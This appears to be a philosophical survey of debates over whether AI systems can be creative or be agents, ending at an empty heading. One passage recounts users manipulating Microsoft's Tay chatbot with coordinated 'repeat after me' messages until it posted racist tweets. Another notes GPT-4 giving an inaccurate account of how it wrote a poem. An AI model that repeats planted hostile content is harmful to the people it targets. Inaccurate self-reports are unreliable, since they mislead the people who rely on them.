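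Some of the evidence for this view is weaker than the rest. Some proponents write that a model never "realizes" its mistake unless someone prompts it, but newer models sometimes correct themselves unprompted. They also say that a model's activity does not directly affect it. This is usually true while people are using the model, but during reinforcement learning, the scores its answers receive are used to change it. A better argument for the view is that those scores come from outside, so a low score isn't bad for the model in the way that hunger is bad for an animal.

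Barandiaran and Almendros still need to explain why the output looks so purposeful. They say a model's work is "purpose-structured" without being purposeful. If a user asks for a letter of complaint about a broken kettle, the model describes the fault, gives the date of purchase and demands a refund. The order suits the purpose because people who wanted refunds wrote letters like this, but nothing in the model wants a refund. They also call its work "purpose-bounded", because later training keeps the output within what people can recognise as serving a purpose.

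This explanation works best for pretraining. It is less complete for reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer, because some of the purposeful structure a model learns that way may not come from human examples. Barandiaran and Almendros can still argue that the purpose belongs to whoever set the problem.

They also distinguish operations, which machines carry out, from actions, which agents perform. A "task" can be described as either, and they list "painter" and "writer" among the words that apply to both people and machines. They can therefore call an image model a painter, since it performs the task of painting, while denying that it acts. They reject the view that language models are mere "stochastic parrots" and prefer to call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks".

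### Jaeger on algorithmic mimicry

Jaeger sides firmly with those who call AI programs parrots. He would rename artificial intelligence "algorithmic mimicry" and drop the term "AI agent", because a program always acts on behalf of a person or organisation. Nadin (2018), in *Machine intelligence*, had already claimed that computation can only mimic the creative aspects of life, because living things anticipate while artificial ones react. Jaeger agrees that organisms anticipate but bases his case on three differences between organisms and algorithms.

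One difference between organisms and algorithms is that organisms manufacture themselves. Another is that engineers keep software as separate as possible from the hardware it runs on, whereas an organism has no such division. Jaeger therefore thinks that putting an algorithm in a robot would not make it an agent. He predicts that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biology laboratory.

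The remaining difference is that an organism lives in what he calls a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading and the problem itself may be unclear. An algorithm exists in a small world, where its instructions and data define everything in advance.

This last difference is doubtful for generative models. A picture file has a precisely defined format, but that does not make "paint an enigmatic smile" a well-defined problem. Signals reach the human brain in a limited format too, as nerve impulses. Jaeger also says that a purely formal system has no room for double meanings, although Barandiaran and Almendros note that language models can explain jokes, with some limitations. Whether the models understand the jokes is a further question.

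Jaeger's conclusion about general intelligence also depends partly on his definition, which includes setting one's own goals. If a program cannot do that, it lacks general intelligence in his sense no matter how well it paints or writes. The definition does not show that creating a picture requires setting one's own goals.

### Zappulli on the giant gourd

Perception plays a larger part in Zappulli's argument in *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity* (2026). He draws on the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist text from ancient China. In one story, a king gives Huizi an enormous gourd. Huizi tries to use it as a water container, but it is too heavy to lift. He splits it to make a ladle, but it is too big to scoop anything, so he destroys it. His friend Zhuangzi asks why he did not turn it into a vessel and float on the rivers and lakes.

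On Zappulli's reading, Huizi ran through the uses for gourds that his society had taught him and got stuck when none of them worked, while Zhuangzi adapted by seeing the gourd differently. Zappulli contrasts this with Margaret Boden's theory, which describes creativity as operations on concepts, such as combining ideas one already has. He says that language models do exactly this with tokens. If Boden is right, it is easy to conclude that they are creative.

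Zappulli argues that the *Zhuangzi* offers a deeper account of creating. The text describes reality as having a natural structure that does not depend on human purposes, but also as a "big clump". He takes this to mean that the world is a certain way but can be divided up in different ways, much as people can see different things in the same inkblot. He thinks that creating means finding a new way of grasping the world, and that only a living, perceiving body can do this.

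The story supports Zappulli's account of creativity better than his claim about bodies. Huizi has a body and has handled the gourd, but he gets stuck. Zhuangzi finds a new use for it just from hearing Huizi describe it. Zappulli could reply that Zhuangzi understood the description only because he had spent his life seeing and touching things, including boats and water. That is plausible for Zhuangzi, but a system might still be able to learn enough about floating from other people's descriptions.

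The comparison with tokens also needs more support. The fact that a model combines existing tokens does not show that it only combines existing ideas. A poet uses existing words, but the poem may still present its subject in a new way. Zappulli needs a reason to think that combining existing tokens cannot produce new ways of grasping things.

### Asking a program why

In *Addressing the "Why?" in Computational Creativity*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017) propose finding out whose aims a creative program serves by repeatedly asking it why it did what it did. They imagine doing this with the Painting Fool, which Colton had developed over more than a decade in the hope that people would eventually take it seriously as an artist. At one exhibition, it painted visitors' portraits and wrote a commentary on them.

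Suppose the program can answer any question but must tell the truth. A visitor asks why it painted her portrait that way, and it answers that it used a newspaper article it was reading to simulate a mood. When she asks why it was reading the newspaper, it answers that its programmer told it to, because an interesting backstory would make it appear more creative. Guckelsberger and colleagues find this circular, since the program appears to have its own reasons only because someone wanted it to look creative.

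A more elaborate program can explain more of its choices, but it still reaches one it cannot explain. Colton and a colleague devised a way for software to invent consistent preferences, for example about colour. The program could then truthfully explain a portrait by its preferences, but not why it had invented those preferences.

Giving the program a body does not solve the problem either. Shimon, a robot that plays the marimba, improvises with a human pianist, but its designers set its goals, and it fails if the pianist departs from the expected pattern. The small robots in the Curious Whispers project look for tunes moderately different from those they have heard, and compose their own when the other robots' tunes are dull. They have a kind of built-in curiosity, which Brainard found missing in ChatGPT. But Guckelsberger and colleagues ask why a robot should be curious at all when it could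 hide in a dark room, and the answer is again that its designers chose curiosity.

Their solution is to build a much simpler agent, one for which the explanation of its actions ends with the agent itself. They adopt two conditions from the researchers Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke. The agent must have constitutive autonomy, which means it produces and maintains its own identity, and adaptivity, which means it regulates its behaviour to stay within the limits of what it can survive. If asked why it did something, such an agent could truthfully answer that it would otherwise have ceased to exist.

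Guckelsberger and colleagues argue that an agent like this must be creative, both in making itself and in adapting, in the minimal sense of doing things that are new and valuable to the agent itself. They accept that any living being may be creative in this sense. They also think engineers might build such agents as simulations, as robots or through synthetic biology, so their version of the enactive view does not exclude all machines. They caution that the two conditions may not be sufficient for intentional agency, and they leave the gap between a minimal agent and a human artist to further research.

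The same questioning can also cast doubt on whether people's aims are their own. A painter who prefers muted colours may have picked this up from a teacher, and she did not choose a brain that enjoys painting. Guckelsberger and colleagues acknowledge that human values come partly from other people. An aim can therefore start with someone else and still become one's own. For example, breeders gave border collies the urge to herd because farmers found it useful, but the dogs themselves want to herd. An enactivist can answer that the breeders shaped an animal that already had needs, whereas the Painting Fool had none.

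### Whether aims depend on staying alive

Everything that uncontroversially has aims of its own is alive. That could be because aims require self-maintenance, or because evolution happened to produce them that way. Birhane and McGann say that language models reveal no more about human language than an Airbus does about how hummingbirds fly. But an Airbus does fly, and before people built aircraft, someone might have concluded from birds, bats and insects that flight requires a living body.

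Enactivists can reply that pursuing an aim differs from flying because success has to matter to whoever has the aim. If having an aim only requires adjusting one's behaviour to reach a result, a heat-seeking missile has one, since it changes course when its target turns. But hitting the target does the missile no good, whereas a fox that misses the rabbit goes hungry. The enactive account explains this difference well, but it does not follow that creating something requires aims like the fox's.

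Human art is harder to connect with survival. A novelist may ruin her health to finish a book that earns her nothing. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice among organisms as benefiting relatives or other members of the species, and treats suicide as a special case in which people override a survival instinct. Neither explanation fits the novelist very well. Barandiaran and Almendros can say, more convincingly, that she is preserving her identity as a writer.

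But if habits can be a source of standards, it is less clear why they must belong to something alive. A system that kept learning from its own work and developed standards that it worked to maintain might have something like a writer's identity. Most current models do not learn this way while in use, but developers could build models that do.

Other accounts of what makes an aim one's own do not start from survival. Aeon's *If we hope to build artificial souls, where should we start?* follows Immanuel Kant and G. W. F. Hegel in holding that freedom makes human beings unique, and suggests that people might recreate it in machines by understanding its parts. Guckelsberger and colleagues also draw on Kant, but on his idea that living things are causes and effects of themselves. If freedom is what matters, an aim might belong to a system that could adopt or reject it for reasons, even if the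 system had no body to keep alive.

### Robots that recharge and agents that run for days

On the enactive account, a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery is low does not have needs of its own, even though it secures its own power. An engineer chose the battery level at which it turns back. More importantly, the robot does not have to keep remaking itself to exist. It stays intact with a flat battery and works again once someone charges it, whereas an animal that runs out of energy dies and decays.

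A robot would come closer to having needs of its own if it had to find its own power, repair its worn parts and keep renewing its control system, which would break down for good if it stopped. Its standards would then depend on what keeps it going. Guckelsberger and colleagues could accept this robot as a candidate for minimal agency. Jaeger would reject it if an algorithm controlled it, since he holds that no purely algorithmic system can be an agent, even with a robotic body. He does not think bacteria's need for sugar is any less their own because evolution gave it to them, so he would have trouble objecting that engineers designed the robot's needs.

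Software agents that work for days raise a different problem for the enactive account. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. An agent can save notes and plans and read them later. The longer it runs, the more its behaviour depends on its own earlier output and the less on the original prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that adding these abilities partly satisfies interactional asymmetry.

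Long tasks also require an agent to notice when something has gone wrong. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that small errors can accumulate when nobody is watching: an agent making a cake with 98% accuracy might put eggshells in the mixture and leave it in the fridge. An agent that works for days and catches such mistakes is harder to describe as merely reacting to a prompt. But it is still checking the cake against someone else's request, and nothing happens to the model if the cake is ruined.

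A company could make an agent earn the money for its own computing and shut the agent down if it failed. The agent would have to keep acting to keep running. This resembles precariousness, but it is unclear what would be at risk. Nobody can restart a dead bacterium, but the company could restart the same model from a stored copy, with all its notes.

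## The view that AI systems can be creative

Philosophers defend the creativity of AI systems in two ways. Some deny that creativity requires intentional agency, so they have to find something other than intention to separate creativity from luck. Others accept the requirement but argue that a machine can meet it, and they have to explain what agency is without assuming that only people or living things can have it.

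### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Much of the vocabulary of this debate comes from Margaret Boden, whose theory Zappulli criticises. She held that creative ideas are new, surprising and valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and Creativity* (2025), which reviews the debate since the 1950s, takes these three features as its thread. Boden thought that ideas surprise people in different ways, depending on which kind of creativity produced them:

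- Combining brings familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when T. S. Eliot compares the evening sky to an anaesthetised patient on a table.
- Exploring means working within an established style or way of thinking, which Boden called a conceptual space, and finding something there that nobody had noticed. A composer who writes a new fugue is exploring.
- Transforming means changing one of the rules that define the space, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Arnold Schoenberg did this when he stopped writing music in a home key.

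None of these definitions includes intention. A computer can combine items from a list, try out what a set of rules allows, or alter the rules at random. But Boden thought AI would find it harder to evaluate new ideas than to generate them. This difficulty matters most for transformation, because a random change to the rules of music usually produces noise. Besides changing the rules, Schoenberg had to recognise that his change was worth keeping.

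In 1998, Boden wrote that the ultimate vindication of AI creativity would be a program whose ideas at first perplexed or even repelled people, but which persuaded them that the ideas were valuable. She thought this was a very long way off. Langland-Hassan, in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that the board game Go has brought it considerably closer. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies that experts did not recognise, and human players' moves have since become better and more varied. But AlphaGo persuaded people by winning, and a program that painted in a repellent new style would need another way to change people's minds, because a painting has no final score.

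Boden also doubted that surprising ideas are enough for creativity. She suggested that it requires autonomy, and thought it unclear whether AI systems have any. At her strictest, she added intentions, values, emotions and consciousness, making a list that comes close to describing a human being. A defender of AI can accept Boden's three kinds of creativity and ask why a system capable of all three would still need every trait on that list.

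### Judging the product alone

The psychologist Teresa Amabile offers a simple reason for dropping the intentional agency condition. She thinks that people judging creativity "shouldn't need to know where a product came from" and need to ask only whether it is new compared with other things of its kind and suits some task or problem. She had developed a way of measuring creativity along these lines in the early 1980s. People who know a field, such as poets judging poems, independently rate a set of works without being given a definition of creativity. If their ratings agree closely enough, researchers treat the average as a measure of each work's creativity, and the method does not exclude poems written by machines.

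Pearson and colleagues add that knowing who made something can distort people's judgement. They cite studies in which people valued works less, and were less likely to call them creative, when they believed that AI had made them. In some of these studies, people preferred the AI's works when they were unlabelled or mislabelled. This may be partly because people treat effort as a sign of creativity and assume that the machine made none.

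Whether a label saying who or what made a poem distorts people's judgement depends on what they are judging. The label should not affect how original they find the wording, but it is relevant to whether the poem is sincere or its writer was creative. Similarly, a collector who pays less for a painting after learning that it is a forgery is responding to its origin, not misjudging its colours. The studies show that beliefs about the maker affect judgements of creativity, but they do not show that this effect is a mistake.

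Sceptics also object that luck can produce a good product, as in Gaut's example of spilled paint. In *Theoretical Overlap and Pragmatic Discrepancies Among Philosophy, Psychology, and Engineering*, Runco writes of the "ostensible creativity of AI". He thinks people who credit AI with creativity look at its output and ignore the process.

A compromise is possible because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) points out, people apply the word "creative" to persons, processes and products. *Creative products and creative processes* explores separating the product from the producer. A generated picture is a creative product if it is new, surprising and valuable. The system is a creative producer only if it meets a further condition, such as consciousness, agency, autonomy or awareness of its own thinking. Current systems would then make creative things without being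 creative themselves.

The distinction between creative products and creative producers would explain why the readers Stokes and Paul imagine still admire the pictures after learning that a program made them, but hesitate to call the program creative. But it does not show that producers must meet a further condition. A defender of AI could accept the distinction and say that a creative producer is anything that reliably makes creative products.

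### Neither accident nor intention

Reliability is important because it rules out luck without requiring intention. Langland-Hassan attributes it to training. He contrasts trained networks with older AI programs, which followed explicit if-then rules. Following such rules is not creative, in his view, because whoever wrote them must already have had all the interesting results in mind. Training instead adjusts a neural network's connections until it gives good results. Nobody writes the rules for it, and people may never find out what rule it has come to follow.

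This is a little unfair to the older programs. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed rules that people had written, but its programmers could not foresee its moves. Still, Langland-Hassan is right that a trained network does not get its pictures from a programmer's list.

Langland-Hassan compares this kind of network with the songwriter Neil Young, who says he stops working as soon as he starts trying to think, and begins again when an idea comes "out of nowhere". Langland-Hassan concludes that Young does not generate such songs intentionally. They are not flukes either, because Young's genes and past experiences have tuned him to write songs of a distinctive kind. Training similarly tunes a network by adjusting millions of numbers.

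Defenders of the intentional agency condition can find more intention in this story than Langland-Hassan does. Young sits down to write, notices when he is forcing a song, and stops. Paul and Stokes treat Pollock's work as intentional as a whole even if he did not intend each part, and defenders can treat Young's the same way.

The comparison with tuning has another limit. A wind chime is also tuned, and on a gusty day it plays a sequence of notes that nobody has heard before. The music is pleasant and the notes harmonise by design, but few people would call the chime creative. Tuning is a reply to the argument from spilled paint, but it does not explain what Young has that the chime lacks.

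Langland-Hassan himself thinks current systems may lack an individual perspective. A general-purpose image model learns from almost every picture its developers can collect, so it may have no distinctive voice. He suggests that models trained on small, carefully chosen collections might give a stronger impression of having one. A sceptic could reply that such a model would express the taste of the person who chose the collection.

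### Whether AI can have flair

With his notion of flair, Gaut tries to specify in more detail what a creative process needs. He arrived at it by excluding four kinds of process: accidents, mechanical searches, painting by numbers, and the painting of chimpanzees and young children who keep adding to a picture until someone takes it away. These exclusions explain why he requires purpose, understanding, judgement and evaluation.

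Gaut thinks computers fail these requirements, but Helliwell argues that they can meet all of them except perhaps understanding. A GAN starts from random numbers, but it has learned what the pictures in its training data are like, so its results are not pure luck. Nobody gave it exact rules for making each picture, so it is not painting by numbers either.

Programs that search mechanically are a harder case for this view. Gaut calls Deep Blue's method "the epitome of an uncreative way to play chess", because the program surveyed vast numbers of positions and picked the move most likely to win. AlphaGo also searches, but more selectively. One network selects promising moves, another estimates how good a position is, and the program simulates games to see where the moves lead. Lee Sedol had thought AlphaGo was "merely a machine" until its thirty-seventh move in one of their games persuaded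 him that it was creative. Helliwell doubts that Gaut can easily rule out AlphaGo as creative, but she prefers to rely on image models, which do not search through a list of possibilities.

Helliwell also argues that AI systems can be skilled. According to Gaut, a skill is an ability that not everyone shares, that counts as an accomplishment, and that its owner can practise and learn. Helliwell replies that only some systems make good pictures, that they generate pictures repeatedly, and that training improves them. Her case is weakest on accomplishment. She says that we may consider a system accomplished if we can attribute responsibility for the work to it, but the critics dispute whether we can.

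Gaut's main objection to the claim that computers can be creative is that creativity requires understanding, which he thinks they may be unable to have. Helliwell points out that he sometimes asks for "understanding or skill", so skill alone might be enough. She argues that someone can have one without the other, since great athletes do not always make great coaches. But an athlete who cannot explain the game may still understand it well enough to see where an opponent is about to run. The example shows that people can be skilled without being able to explain what they do, but it less clearly shows that they can be skilled without any understanding.

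Helliwell attributes evaluation to the discriminator, the network that scores a GAN's pictures during training. But the discriminator normally plays no part after training, when the generator turns random numbers into a picture without checking the result. For the Belamy portrait, people at Obvious looked through the pictures and chose which to print, much as the chimpanzee's trainer decides when to take the painting away.

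Helliwell's partial answer is that evaluation can happen at any point in the process, as when a child carefully paints a pink cat and then ruins it by adding more paint. If training is part of the process, the discriminator's scores may count as evaluation. Agents that compare a draft poster with the client's request are a better example for her view, because they evaluate the particular work they are making.

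Gaut introduced flair as part of an account of creative agency, which raises the question of whether flair can exist without agency. Helliwell thinks it can. In her view, AI systems are not full agents, because full agency requires intentions, but they can still act purposively. Thomson-Jones would reply that such a system only models some of the functions of agency. Helliwell could agree and still call the system creative. They disagree about whether a process needs full agency to be creative. The four cases Gaut excludes do not settle this, because Helliwell can exclude them too.

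### Creative ability

Pearson, Dennis and Cheong think that tuning does not adequately explain why intentions seem so important to creativity. They propose that something is creative if its new and valuable products come from a creative ability, meaning that it is organised so that it could repeatedly make such products without relying on chance. Intentions are evidence of this ability, but something could have the ability without them.

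*Creativity Reconsidered* is still a preprint, and its first version made a different proposal. That version defined a creative system as one that can consistently generate new and valuable things, but kept the intentional agency condition for particular purposes. For example, psychologists studying human creativity need to exclude answers written by chatbots, and courts need to know who intended a fraud. A love letter also loses its value if the sender did not mean it, whether ChatGPT or a human ghostwriter wrote it.

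Consistency alone is a poor test of creativity for people who produce a single great work, such as Emily Brontë, who published only one novel, *Wuthering Heights*. The current version of the paper explains that she was still creative because she planned the book, overcame obstacles and solved many smaller problems while writing it, so we can infer that she had the ability to write others. The first version already allowed for potential consistency, but the current one gives more detail on how to recognise it.

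Pearson and colleagues list several signs that a system has creative ability: it has repeatedly produced new and valuable things, the results do not look random, it seems to have intended them, it shows a reflective understanding of them, it was designed to produce them, and it responds to obstacles. None of these signs is necessary, and some give stronger support than others in a particular case.

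This proposal also changes what it means to call something creative. Pearson and colleagues think the word expresses approval, which becomes praise when the creator is a person. On this view, people can approve of an AI system's ability without thinking it deserves credit, so the praise argument no longer excludes AI. A defender of that argument could reply that people also approve of a tree that reliably bears good fruit, so approval does not capture what is special about calling someone creative.

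Two of Pearson and colleagues' examples of AI responding to obstacles are weaker than they suggest. They say that a GAN evaluates its outputs and refines them if they do not fit the prompt. But a basic GAN like the one Obvious used has no prompt, and its discriminator evaluates outputs only during training. They also say that a language model can change its approach if a user interrupts to complain that its story is not creative. The model does respond in this case, but the user noticed the problem and supplied the standard. A system that rejected its own dull opening and tried another would be better evidence.

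### Whether evolution is creative

Evolution seems to have creative ability as Pearson and colleagues define it, since it has repeatedly produced new and useful things, such as eyes and wings. Adrian Currie and Derek Turner argue that it also has a kind of flair. According to Helliwell, they describe evolution as spontaneous, sensitive to its surroundings and able to combine, explore and transform, without goals or understanding. If evolution meets the definition, that would count against the definition for Gaut, who denies that a tree can be creative.

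Pearson and colleagues consider it an advantage that their account counts evolution as creative, because many people call nature creative. They suggest that evolution seems less creative than a person because we can see in much finer detail how people produce their work, so we can be more confident that people have a creative ability.

But being less sure that something is creative is different from thinking it is less creative. A biologist might know exactly how the eye evolved and be certain that natural selection can produce such things, yet still think a painter more creative. If people really think evolution is less creative, and are not merely less sure that it is creative, Pearson and colleagues need another explanation.

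Whether it is a fault for the definition to include evolution depends on what the definition is for. An engineer looking for reliable sources of new and useful designs has good reason to include it, since people have copied many designs from nature. A person who wants to know whether an image model does what a painter does will learn little from a definition that also covers natural selection. Under this definition, someone could call AI creative and still believe it has no more in common with a painter than evolution has.

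The wind chime is a harder case for Pearson and colleagues than evolution. It repeatedly plays new and pleasant sequences of notes, and someone designed it to do so. They could accept that it has a very slight creative ability, or say that its range is too narrow to count. They could also require a creative system to respond to obstacles, which would exclude the chime but include evolution. Responsiveness would then be necessary for creativity rather than just a sign of it, and current AI systems would qualify only if they could adjust their own work well enough.

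### How people talk about creative machines

Pearson and colleagues argue that a theory of creativity should broadly fit the way people use the word. To see how that use is changing, they counted the phrases "AI creates", "scientist creates" and "painter creates" for the first version of their paper. They searched Google's collection of printed books from 1900 to 2022, and News on the Web, a collection of 23.5 billion words from online newspapers and magazines, from 2010 to 2022. The use of "AI creates" rose clearly in both.

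This phrase is as weak a guide to what writers believe as "creative AI", because a search for it also finds headlines about AI creating jobs or security risks. Pearson and colleagues think critical or ironic uses are unlikely to explain such a large rise, but that does not rule out the headlines about jobs as an explanation.

The amount of writing about AI has also grown. The news figures are counts of how often each phrase appeared, so they would rise if journalists wrote more about AI, even if they were no more inclined to call it creative. Comparing AI with scientists and painters helps to rule out growth in the collection as the cause, but not growth in coverage of AI. To rule that out, the researchers would need to divide each phrase's count by the total number of mentions of AI.

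The text also ends in 2022. Google's data stopped there, so Pearson and colleagues ended the news search in the same year, although they ran the searches in November 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so almost all of the text comes from before most people had used a chatbot that could write a poem. Pearson and colleagues describe the evidence as suggestive, not conclusive.

In *Creative Agents*, Moruzzi (2022) tested whether people who see more agency in a system also see more creativity in it. She surveyed 161 people online in July 2021. They read two short texts, one about painting a picture and the other about discovering a vaccine. Moruzzi varied whether a person, an AI system or a team of both did the work. The participants then rated the agency and creativity involved and said how far they considered each the author of the result.

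Moruzzi found the link between agency and creativity that Pearson and colleagues describe, and also that people who saw more agency saw more authorship. Participants rated AI systems lower than humans in both stories. When a person and an AI system worked together, most participants described the AI as a tool in their comments, and many were reluctant to give machines control of the creative process. In a summary of the study, Moruzzi (2023) cautions that the results might differ now that people talk to AI systems in ordinary language and often hear others describe them as assistants or collaborators.

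The correlation between ratings of agency and creativity does not show that people consider agency necessary for creativity. Pearson and colleagues can instead explain it by saying that people treat signs of agency as evidence of creative ability. To test between these explanations, a researcher could describe a system that reliably makes original and valuable pictures, state that it has no intentions, and ask people whether it is creative.

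### The intentional stance

Philosophers who keep the agency condition need an account of agency that a machine could satisfy. Many start from what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance towards a chess computer predicts its next move by assuming that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a sensible move. Studying its circuits or working through its program would take far too long during a game.

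Dennett thought that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it has them predicts its behaviour reliably and reveals a pattern that other methods would miss. He recalled a programmer who complained that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. Nothing in the program's code stated this, but opponents could rely on the program to play that way. Dennett held that there is no fact beyond this pattern about whether the program really thinks it.

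On this view, an agent that sends a new prompt because a poster's title is misspelt may want the title to be correct. If the image generator stops working, the agent may try another one. An observer who assumes that the agent wants a correct title can predict both actions without knowing how the model works.

A sceptic can object that treating a language model as if it had aims will often predict what it writes even if it is only a good imitation, because it learned from text by people who had aims. Barandiaran and Almendros would call the result purpose-structured but deny that the model has any purpose. Dennett's approach suggests the reply that imitating an aim would be no different from having one if the system kept adapting its methods to reach the same result, even in circumstances unlike anything in its training data.

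Enactivists will not accept this reply, because they think an aim must matter to whatever has it. But both sides can agree that a system lacks an aim if its apparently purposeful behaviour stops as soon as circumstances change.

### Dung's dimensions of agency

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses Dennett's approach for the most basic part of a graded account. He thinks that agency has five dimensions, so that one system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others:

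- A system is goal-directed if it seeks or maintains certain states in many different situations. A chess program qualifies, but a pocket calculator does not, because attributing a goal to it does not help anyone predict what it will do.
- It is autonomous if it can act without someone setting it off. Its autonomy is greater if it learns about the world and can develop goals that its designer did not give it.
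- It has efficacy if it can affect the world without a person acting on its behalf.
- It can plan if it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, and has learned that some results are worth achieving because they lead to others.
- It has intentionality if it acts for reasons. Dung thinks it is enough for this that the system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and accept or revise them.

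The other four require at least some goal-directedness. Dung also distinguishes habits from a more demanding kind of goal-directedness, in which a system represents the result of an action separately from how much it values that result. In one test psychologists use on animals, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and an experimenter then makes it dislike the food by pairing it with nausea. The rat will then press less if it is working for the food, but will carry on as before if it is pressing out of habit.

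According to Dung, a language model without tools scores low on autonomy and efficacy because it waits for a prompt and only produces text. A model that can use tools and work for days scores higher on both. But creativity probably does not depend on either. Dung says that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby had this condition when he dictated his memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, by blinking one eyelid. A chatbot's low efficacy therefore does not show that it cannot be creative.

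The kind of goal matters more. Dung suggests that we can best predict a large language model, at least one that has had only pretraining, by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. A model could have that goal without aiming to write a good poem. A defender of AI creativity has to show that some system's behaviour is directed at making the work good, for example by showing that it keeps revising a poem until the poem improves.

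Paul and Stokes require intentional action, which corresponds most closely to Dung's last dimension. Current systems struggle most to reflect on reasons. The philosopher Amy Kind suggests that we may not be able to judge whether machines are creative until they can explain how they arrived at their work. When Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 to explain a poem it had written, the model replied that it had chosen to rhyme alternate lines, but the poem was in rhyming couplets.

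This is good evidence that the explanation was unreliable, but weaker evidence about how GPT-4 wrote the poem. People also give false accounts of their own choices, and Langland-Hassan notes that many artists say they do not know where their best ideas come from. An artist can have reasons for a line without being able to state them later. On Dung's account, however, a system that could never examine its reasons might not be an intentional agent, though he leaves open whether there are other ways to become one.

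Other philosophers set a lower standard. *Creativity, Agency, and AI* suggests that creativity may need only a minimal kind of agency, in which a system acts towards an end without having mental states. Many more machines would meet this standard, but a sceptic who accepts Paul and Stokes's arguments can say that it replaces their condition with an easier one.

Thomson-Jones would object to all of these accounts that a program can model agency but never have it. Dung does not refute this objection. He assumes that artificial agents are conceptually possible, reasoning that an account that ruled them out would be useless for comparing AI systems. This assumption is reasonable for his purposes. We can use his account to compare how closely different systems resemble agents, but not to persuade someone who thinks that no program could be an agent.

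### McClelland on consciousness

Dung defines agency without mentioning consciousness because consciousness is very hard to study and because a separate concept of agency can explain differences between systems that consciousness does not. He acknowledges that these reasons concern the usefulness of his account, and that intentional action might still require consciousness.

McClelland calls the dispute over whether agency requires experience a stalemate. Suppose a machine selects goals, plans how to reach them and revises its plans for good reasons, and nobody can tell whether it is conscious. Philosophers who define agency by what a system does will say the machine is an agent. Those who think agency requires experience will say it may only be behaving like one. Observing more of its behaviour will not settle the dispute, because both sides already agree about how it behaves.

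The stalemate also creates a problem for sceptics. According to Thought Economics, McClelland thinks we do not know whether AI could be conscious. If he is right, and if agency requires consciousness, we also do not know whether these systems are agents. Sceptics who rely on consciousness could then claim only that nobody has shown AI systems to be creative, not that the systems lack creativity.

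## The view that the creative activity belongs to people and their practices

Some philosophers and social scientists locate creativity in people and their practices. They think the dispute over consciousness stalls partly because both sides look for creativity inside the machine. A person types a prompt into a system that engineers built from other people's pictures, picks one of the results and shows it to an audience, which decides whether it is any good. On this view, the creative activity is what all these people do, so asking whether the model has a mind or only imitates one is misplaced.

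### Words such as "learns" and "masters"

Brooker, Dutton and Mair argue in *The new ghosts in the machine* that the question rests on a mistake about language. They draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from how people use them in particular activities. When an engineer says that a program is learning, her colleagues know what she means. The mistake is to take the word out of that setting and ask whether the program *really* learns, as though "learning" named a hidden process that people and programs might share.

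Brooker and colleagues take their example of "masters" from AlphaGo. They say its developers at DeepMind accept that the program does not know how to play Go, or even that it is playing. Yet the developers called their papers about it "Mastering the Game of Go". Brooker and colleagues do not dispute the engineering result, but they think that calling it mastery turns it into a philosophical claim.

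They also reproduce messages between two data scientists who were improving a program that selected news articles for businesses. The pair discussed "training" the program, and one asked the other to run a "trained eye" over the data. Neither seemed to think these were the same kind of training. For the program, improvement meant higher scores, such as correctly rejecting 91% of irrelevant examples instead of 54%.

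Taking such words at face value can also hide who is responsible for what a program does. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to adapt to its conversations. Malicious users soon noticed that Tay repeated phrases they sent it. They coordinated their messages and used a "repeat after me" function to make it store whole statements. Within 16 hours Tay had produced nearly 100,000 tweets, many of them racist or misogynistic, and Microsoft shut it down.

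Brooker and colleagues question the natural description of Tay as having learned to be racist, pointing out that its users were not treating it as someone they could persuade. They told it to "repeat after me", which people rarely say to each other outside a language class or a singing lesson. The users were experimenting on a program that Microsoft had failed to give a filter, so any blame belongs to people for what they did or neglected to do.

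Brooker and colleagues go further and argue that more complicated programs give no better reason to take words like "learns" literally. They wrote a short program that generates random numbers and lists those it has already produced so that it can discard repeats. Someone could say that it "learns" which numbers to avoid, or equally that it stores numbers and checks each new one against the list. The researchers think context decides which description is appropriate, and that neither reveals what the program is in itself.

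This example shows less than Brooker and colleagues want it to. A neuroscientist can describe a child's memory as changes in the connections between cells, but the child has still learned something. So a mechanical description does not make the ordinary one untrue. Brooker and colleagues could reply that "learn" got its meaning from children and not from cells or programs. But if use settles meaning, a change in use can change it. If people came to call AI systems creative as readily as they now call them fast, Brooker and colleagues could not object merely because the word once applied only to people.

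### Models as libraries and markets

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what other people know. A market price, for example, sums up the knowledge of many buyers and sellers. A baker can respond to a bad harvest just by noticing that flour costs more, even though the price leaves out almost everything about the harvest.

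In their view, a model similarly provides an incomplete but useful summary of an enormous body of human work. It also lets people rearrange that work, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Farrell and Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology*, add that although the user has the illusion of dealing only with a machine, anyone with the right access to a model and its data can trace connections from its output to particular texts and the people who wrote them.

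Farrell and colleagues think this illusion comes easily because people have always used invented characters to pass on information. They describe chatbots as successors to Hercules and Peter Rabbit. By contrast, people and other animals act on a changing world, revise their ideas about it and come up with new goals. Farrell and colleagues say that without these abilities, a cultural technology would have nothing to pass on.

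The comparison with libraries fits best when a model produces something close to what a person wrote. The comparison with markets also covers new outputs, but it makes those outputs harder to credit to people. The price of flour results from thousands of decisions, though nobody decides what it will be. If a generated portrait is like a price, people's activity explains how it came about, but it may not be anyone's work.

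### Acceptance by a community

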